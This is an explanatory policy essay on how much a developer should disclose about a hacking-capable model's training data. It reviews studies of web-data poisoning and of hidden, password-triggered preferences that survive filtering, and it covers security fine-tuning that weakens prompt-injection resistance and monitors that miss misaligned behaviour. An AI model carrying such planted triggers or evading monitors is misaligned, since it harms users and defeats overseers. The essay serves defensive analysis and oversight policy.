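*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often planted text would reach a training set. It considers an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites without knowing which pages a developer will collect. About 3.4% of the pages sampled had comments. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final data would have to try about 190,000 pages. The researchers consider this feasible with automation. They simulated the whole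 process and posted nothing on real websites.

Keeping sources secret therefore does not prevent poisoning. But publishing a list of web addresses can make it much easier, because the attacker no longer has to guess which pages are in the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied ten image collections published as such lists. Some of the listed domain names had expired, so anyone could buy them. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections. They knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

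Publishing a list of the web pages a model was trained on endangers people who download those pages later, and perhaps the developer's next model, if the developer goes back to the same sites. It does not endanger the original model, because the developer has already trained it.

A developer can counter this with little effort by publishing a digital fingerprint of each item along with its address. Anyone who downloads an altered item can then detect the change and discard it. Six of the ten collections adopted this method after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. The method also rejects items with harmless changes, such as resized images, and it cannot verify new pages that a listed site adds later.

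An attacker can also benefit from knowing when a developer will collect its data. Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a false edit remains in the official copy if Wikipedia makes that copy before they remove it. Carlini and colleagues found that the timing of these copies was predictable, and recommended making it random or delaying the use of recent edits. A developer can safely disclose that it collected pages in 2025, but it should be more careful about announcing when it will next collect them.

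Publishing filters also lets an attacker test text on them before planting it. Zingg and colleagues find this particularly worrying because filtering is one of the few safeguards that still work after a developer releases a model's weights. But Graf and colleagues estimate that planted comments passed the filters nearly as often as ordinary ones (5.5% compared with 7.2%). The filters screened for badly written or foreign-language text, so keeping their rules secret would have done little to stop planted text in fluent English.

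### Why outsiders rarely find planted material

Open data might still reduce poisoning overall if outsiders could find what attackers had planted. Outsiders can find material they already know how to recognise, as they did with the abuse images in LAION-5B. Planted text is much harder to find, even for someone who knows what to look for.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether a defender with nearly every advantage could clean poisoned training data. They secretly instructed one model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary questions. They then deleted every answer that visibly mentioned or praised the target and trained other models on the rest. These models, including some from a different company, still picked up the preference. The researchers tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, including telling a filtering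 model exactly how the attack worked and what its target was, and having a model rewrite every answer. None reliably removed the preference. Tests of the finished models sometimes revealed that something was wrong, but were less successful when the preference appeared only after a password.

The experiment has limits. In most of the tests, all the fine-tuning examples came from the biased model, and the effect depended on their share of the data. A preference for a country is also very different from a hidden command. But if a defender who knows the attack and its target cannot clean 52,000 examples, volunteers searching trillions of tokens for an unknown fault have little chance of finding it.

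Cruder attacks are easier to catch. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) planted as few as 100 poisoned examples, then removed many of them by filtering out the examples a model had most trouble learning. The filter also removed some good data, and they judged the protection only moderate.

Hu and colleagues found that the most effective kind of planted document was also harder to filter out, because it read like ordinary prose. They consider checking an agent's commands before they run more practical than filtering, and a customer can do this without seeing any training data. They also want developers to treat the origin of training data as part of an agent's security. A source list could help a buyer here by showing, for example, whether Harrier's maker had trained it on unmoderated web comments, though nobody could use the list to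 find a planted document.

### Training another hacking model

Released security data is useful to anyone who wants to train a model on it, whatever their intentions. ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) built a dataset of 54,928 instructions and responses for *CyberLLMInstruct*, partly from public vulnerability records, industry reports and hacking contests, and deliberately included malicious material. They then fine-tuned seven open-weight models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters on it. Fine-tuning each model took less than two days on a computing cluster with a high-end graphics chip.

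The models learned more about security, with Llama 3.1 8B's score on a 10,000-question test rising from 71% to 88.5%. But their safety scores fell in all ten categories of a widely used list of risks in language-model applications. Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads, fell from 0.95 to 0.15 on a scale where 1 is fully secure.

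These scores mostly measure how easily someone can manipulate a model or make it leak information, and the knowledge test consists of questions rather than hacking tasks. The study therefore does not show that the fine-tuned models became dangerous hackers. ElZemity and colleagues also compared each model only with its original version, not with one fine-tuned on harmless text, so they could not tell how much of the damage came from the malicious examples and how much from fine-tuning itself.

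The loss of safety from fine-tuning on security data probably matters more to honest customers than to criminals, who can easily remove an open-weight model's refusals. A company that buys a specialised security model and lets it read untrusted files would want to know that similar training made seven other models easier to manipulate. Developers therefore have reason to disclose that they fine-tuned a model on security data, and to repeat its safety tests after the fine-tuning.

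How much a release helps attackers depends mainly on what they could get without it. Ovadia and colleagues built MiST's security data from public sources and used an open-weight model to rewrite text, so they did not need any leading company to disclose its data. Their training raised average accuracy on security benchmarks by 13.1 percentage points for the smaller of two models and 8.6 for the larger, using a single machine with eight powerful chips.

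| Released material | What others can get without the release | What the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability records and manuals | Nearly all of it, from public websites | Saved time |
| An archive of exploits that are already public | Most of it | A cleaned and sorted copy |
| Conversations that another model wrote | Similar ones, from a model of their own | Saved computing and checking |
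| New demonstrations by expert hackers | Little, unless they hire experts | Skills that may not be written down elsewhere |
| New practice environments with automatic scoring | Public hacking challenges, but not these | Tasks that another model can practise on many times |

Harrier's 40,000 exploits came from a public archive, so publishing them again would give attackers little new. Its 1,200 practice challenges could add much more if the company's staff had designed them, because a rival developer or a criminal group could use them to train a stronger model by reinforcement learning. They would also help people train models that find and fix flaws. Once published, the challenges would be useless as a test, because later models could have practised on them. None of these studies measured how much new demonstrations or environments affect real hacking ability, so the last two rows of the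 table are based on reasoning alone.

Anyone with access to a stronger model can also do without the developer's data by training their own model on the stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Trend Micro's researchers did this on a small scale when they trained a version of Primus on an OpenAI model's correct answers. If a company keeps its training data secret but sells access to its model, others can still copy some of what the model learned. Refusals and monitoring make it harder to collect exploits from a closed model, but they may do little to stop someone collecting examples of ordinary programming or reasoning. The *Phantom Transfer* experiments showed that the copy can also inherit unwanted traits from the original.

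### Why faults in models are harder to repair

A developer cannot repair a model by correcting a few lines of code, as a software vendor often can. Zingg and colleagues report that training a model to forget something, or fine-tuning it to behave better, can hide a fault without removing it. Only retraining from scratch is certain to remove the fault, and few developers would do that for every fault they hear about. Even a model trained on clean data can produce harmful answers.

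Cheaper repairs may be possible. Souly and colleagues think continued training on clean data may eventually remove planted faults in some settings, and Zingg and colleagues cite theoretical work on neutralising certain faults without finding them first. Neither method is yet a dependable way to repair a large model.

Updates are also hard to distribute once the weights are public. People who run a model on their own machines may never hear about an update, and if they have modified the model, the update may not work with their version.

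Even a perfect update might not protect the people at risk. When a hospital patches a flaw in its web server, attackers can no longer use that flaw against it. But if someone finds a jailbreak that makes Harrier attack any target, and its maker releases a corrected version, a criminal will keep the old version and use it against the hospital, even if the hospital has updated its own copy. Poisoning is different, because a hidden fault that runs commands mainly harms the model's users, who are safer once they replace their copy.

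The developer of a closed model can withdraw an old version for everyone, so letting outsiders search the model's training data is much safer than it would be for a model that people have already downloaded.

### Open data compared with open weights

Most of the measured risk of openness comes from releasing model weights. Zingg and colleagues review evidence that attacks using a model's weights can outperform the best attacks that rely only on its answers, and that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals at low cost. Attacks developed on an open-weight model sometimes work on closed models too.

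The paper's case that open data helps attackers consists of the inference about languages, the experiments on lists of web addresses, and the evidence on known filters, which is partly about the training process rather than the data. None of this is comparable to the effect of giving someone a capable model with its refusals removed. The paper's abstract likewise singles out open weights before adding data and training methods.

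The experiments on reuse also depend on open weights. ElZemity and colleagues could fine-tune Llama because Meta had released its weights, and Ovadia and colleagues needed Qwen's open weights. If nobody released capable weights, a criminal with a large collection of exploits would have to train a model from scratch or use a developer's fine-tuning service. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through such a service, so keeping weights closed doesn't completely stop attackers. However, the company running the service can inspect the data customers submit.

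The risks would depend on what Harrier's maker released. If it published the data but kept the weights on its own servers, attackers would still have to get past its identity checks and filters to use Harrier. The main danger would be that someone trained another model on the new practice challenges. If it published the weights but withheld the data, anyone could use Harrier to hack, and the secrecy would mainly make it harder to give a stronger model the same ability.

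### What a summary gives away

A summary of training data helps attackers very little. An attacker who reads "exploit archive, 40,000 programs" learns only that Harrier was trained on a kind of archive he could already visit. Competitors who read a line about 1,200 practice challenges learn that the company trains its model by practice, which they will already assume, and nobody can train a model on the line itself. A breakdown by language could help an attacker slightly with planning, mostly by confirming what he would have guessed.

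The EU's requirement to list the internet domains used most heavily in training comes closest to helping attackers, because they could use the list to choose targets. But the list names whole sites, many of them large and well known, and doesn't reveal which pages the developer will collect next. Graf and colleagues' attacker didn't need the list, and an attacker who had it would still have to get text onto those sites and past the filters.

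A few details could make even a short summary risky. A small contractor that writes a company's practice tasks might become a target for people who want to plant examples in the training data, so the company has good reason not to name it. The company could leave out that name, the dates of future data collection and the exact rules of its filters, and still disclose that it trained on working exploits, roughly how many there were, and whether anyone had checked the practice tasks against the benchmark it advertises.

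## Could different audiences be told different amounts?

Harrier's maker could leave a contractor's name or a filter's rules out of its public summary but let an outside evaluator read them under a confidentiality agreement. A regulator could also demand them. Leading developers began working with outside evaluators in this way during 2026, and EU law already gives officials more detail than it gives the public.

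### Access to a model and access to information

The idea of a middle course between releasing an AI system and keeping it secret owes much to Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). Shevlane thought that an AI system is a tool as well as information, and that debates about publishing AI research treated it too much as information. A developer can keep the system on its own servers and let people use it under restrictions they cannot remove. Verified access for security professionals applies this idea.

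A penetration tester with a Harrier account can use the model's hacking ability without learning what produced it. Harrier's dataset card describes what produced that ability, but reading it doesn't give anyone access to the model. The company can close the tester's account if they misbehave, but it can't take back what someone has learned from the card, so it has to be more careful about who sees sensitive information in the first place.

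A developer can still control how people see information, for example by letting them search a dataset on a company computer in its office. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe "embedded assessments", in which evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. They argue that working on site allows stronger physical security than working remotely. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

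### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave this kind of access to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they have company equipment and workspace and can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company doesn't publish everything evaluators see because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Anthropic therefore expects to share training information with evaluators instead of the public. Evaluators won't necessarily search the training data for exploits, though, because METR's work so far has concerned other risks.

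According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), METR writes its own reports and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

### What withheld evidence can change

An earlier METR review shows how much private detail can matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using a fuller version of the August report than the public had. Anthropic had concluded that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, posed little risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples missing from the public version led them to think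 that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Someone who read only the public version could have reached the right conclusion but trusted the wrong safeguard. That mistake becomes more dangerous as models improve, because their limited ability then offers less protection. The review corrected the mistake without publishing the examples. A similar correction could help a security customer, for instance if an evaluator reported that Harrier's monitor missed more attacks than its maker had implied.

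Jurkovic and colleagues worked under stricter terms than the six METR employees do now. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions. They also relied entirely on the company's internal report, so they would not have known about any problem Anthropic left out of it.

METR had much more access for two assessments it published on 5 November, but the public saw less of the important evidence. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions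 were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore know that METR and Anthropic may disagree about the threshold, but cannot easily judge which is right.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may see, which includes source code, model checkpoints, and "training and evaluation data". But each assessor sees only what OpenAI considers necessary for its task.

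Apollo Research has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control. OpenAI will provide "relevant training data", records of changes to training, and selected models. METR plans to study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date by sampling the model's attempts at training tasks. This could help because the technical methods for verifying training mostly don't cover reinforcement learning. But none of the agreements focuses on hacking, so an assessor might never ask how many practice tasks involved breaking into a network.

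Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will see selected tests and use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can request more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and Transluce will publish both its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Goodfire, by contrast, studies models' internal workings mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish findings.

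The assessors write their own reports, subject to several restrictions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce cannot publish results about unreleased models, but it can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted findings. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

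Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer at Harrier's maker told an evaluator that colleagues had wanted to remove practice attacks on hospital systems, but a manager had kept the attacks to improve test scores. Under Apollo's terms, the evaluator could publish this only with the company's confirmation or other evidence. If the company refused to confirm it, the evaluator could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

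OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the agreements fall short of that promise. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### What EU law reserves for officials and business customers

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to tell some audiences more than others. Providers must give the public a summary of the training data. They must also tell companies that build the model into their own products the type and origin of the data and how it was curated, such as by cleaning and filtering. Providers may still protect trade secrets.

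The most detailed document is the technical documentation, which a provider must keep and give to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. It covers what business customers receive, plus the number of data points, their scope and main characteristics, how the provider obtained and selected them, and how it tried to detect unsuitable sources. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. The Commission can also demand access to the model if it needs to evaluate it.

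Under these rules, an official could ask why a provider had included an exploit archive, which the public summary does not have to explain. But the list of required information does not mention exploits or hacking practice, so the official might have to know to ask about them. Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare either confidential document unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. If Harrier's maker started from a less powerful open-source model, it might be unable to get this information about that model's training data.

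### A proposal for a model that can hack

The table proposes what Harrier's maker should tell each audience if it keeps the weights on its own servers. This division is based on the evidence about attackers and defenders, and on judgement where that evidence is limited. No law or company policy sets it out.

| Item | Public | Vetted customers | Independent evaluators | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
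| Source types | Kinds of source, with rough amounts | Also the origin and licences of security data | Full source list | Full source list on request |
| Filtering decisions | What the company removed, why, and roughly how much | Also known effects on defensive work | Exact rules and samples of removed text | Exact rules on request |
| Exploit datasets | Whether the model trained on working exploits, and roughly how many | Also the kinds of system they target | The files, on company computers | An inventory; the files during an investigation |
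| Practice challenges | How many, and any overlap with advertised tests | Also the skills they exercise | The challenges, on company computers | An inventory; the challenges during an investigation |
| Blocked activities | Categories, with examples | A task-by-task list for their access tier | The full list and the results of tests | The same on request |
| Reasons for rules | The main reason for each rule | Also how the reason applies to borderline tasks | Internal debates and rejected alternatives | The same on request |
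| Detection thresholds | That they exist, and how often filters block legitimate work | How to appeal against a block | Exact values, and how many attacks the filters miss | Exact values during an investigation |

Customers have the strongest claim to be told more than the table allows, since they pay for the model and may have passed strict checks. But there can be a lot of them. If each organisation that holds a secret has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of a leak that year is about 2% with two evaluators and over 99% with 500 customers. The company should therefore give customers only information that would do limited harm if it leaked. A task-by-task list meets this test if the company checks identities well, but a silent monitor's threshold does not.

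Regulators could be given less than evaluators, even though they can demand the files, because an agency that kept copies of every developer's exploits and thresholds would be an attractive target. Evaluators are targets too. METR's *Updates* page reports that in 2026 attackers stole a key for using public models and, in a later incident, probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. It also limits which of its staff can see secrets. For example, only the people evaluating an unreleased model can see what it produces (METR, 2026). Letting outsiders inspect files on the developer's computers avoids creating more copies to protect.

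The last row separates the two error figures because publishing them has different effects. A defender who knows that filters block 5% of legitimate requests can prepare for it. Publishing how many attacks the filters miss could weaken deterrence, but keeping that figure secret also protects a careless company. Evaluators should therefore at least be free to report publicly that enforcement is weak. Deterrence does not justify hiding how many practice challenges appear in an advertised test, because that number would not help anyone attack a system.

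Happe and colleagues suggest that review boards could assess how far a new security model's abilities might spread before anyone publishes it. Such a board could also settle disputes about which column of this table a piece of information belongs in. The developer should not decide alone, because it has commercial reasons to move information out of the public column.

### How much can the public rely on evaluators?

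An evaluator that depends on a company may hesitate to criticise it. Gyges makes this case against METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants, if applied to METR, would probably require it to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

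Funding raises a similar problem. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce avoids part of this problem by taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, but it still depends on OpenAI for access.

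Legal duties can reduce that dependence. Charnock and colleagues point to an Illinois law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they comply with its safety rules. A developer can replace an auditor it dislikes, but it cannot stop having audits. The auditor would be more independent if a public body chose it.

The public still has to trust an independent evaluator's conclusions without being able to check them fully. This is better than relying on the developer alone, especially if several evaluators examine the same claim and publish their methods. But access does not guarantee a thorough investigation. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access relevant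 infrastructure data, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. If evaluators publish such limits, readers know to trust the findings less, which is more useful than a reassuring statement that a review took place.

Redaction is harder to police, since a company can describe an embarrassing fact as confidential. Apollo's terms forbid redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but many unfavourable findings also contain commercial information. If an evaluator found that Harrier had trained on a client's stolen passwords, the company could truthfully call the practice tasks a trade secret. It should be able to remove the passwords and the client's name, but not the fact that it used stolen passwords.

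Charnock and colleagues recommend giving developers only a narrow right to redact, while evaluators keep editorial control and state whether a redaction affects their conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the developer's board and, if that failed, to a government body. Extending SB 53's redaction rule to evaluators' reports would also help, because a regulator could later compare the published version with the original. Before removing a sentence, the company would then have to consider how its explanation would look to someone who could read the original.
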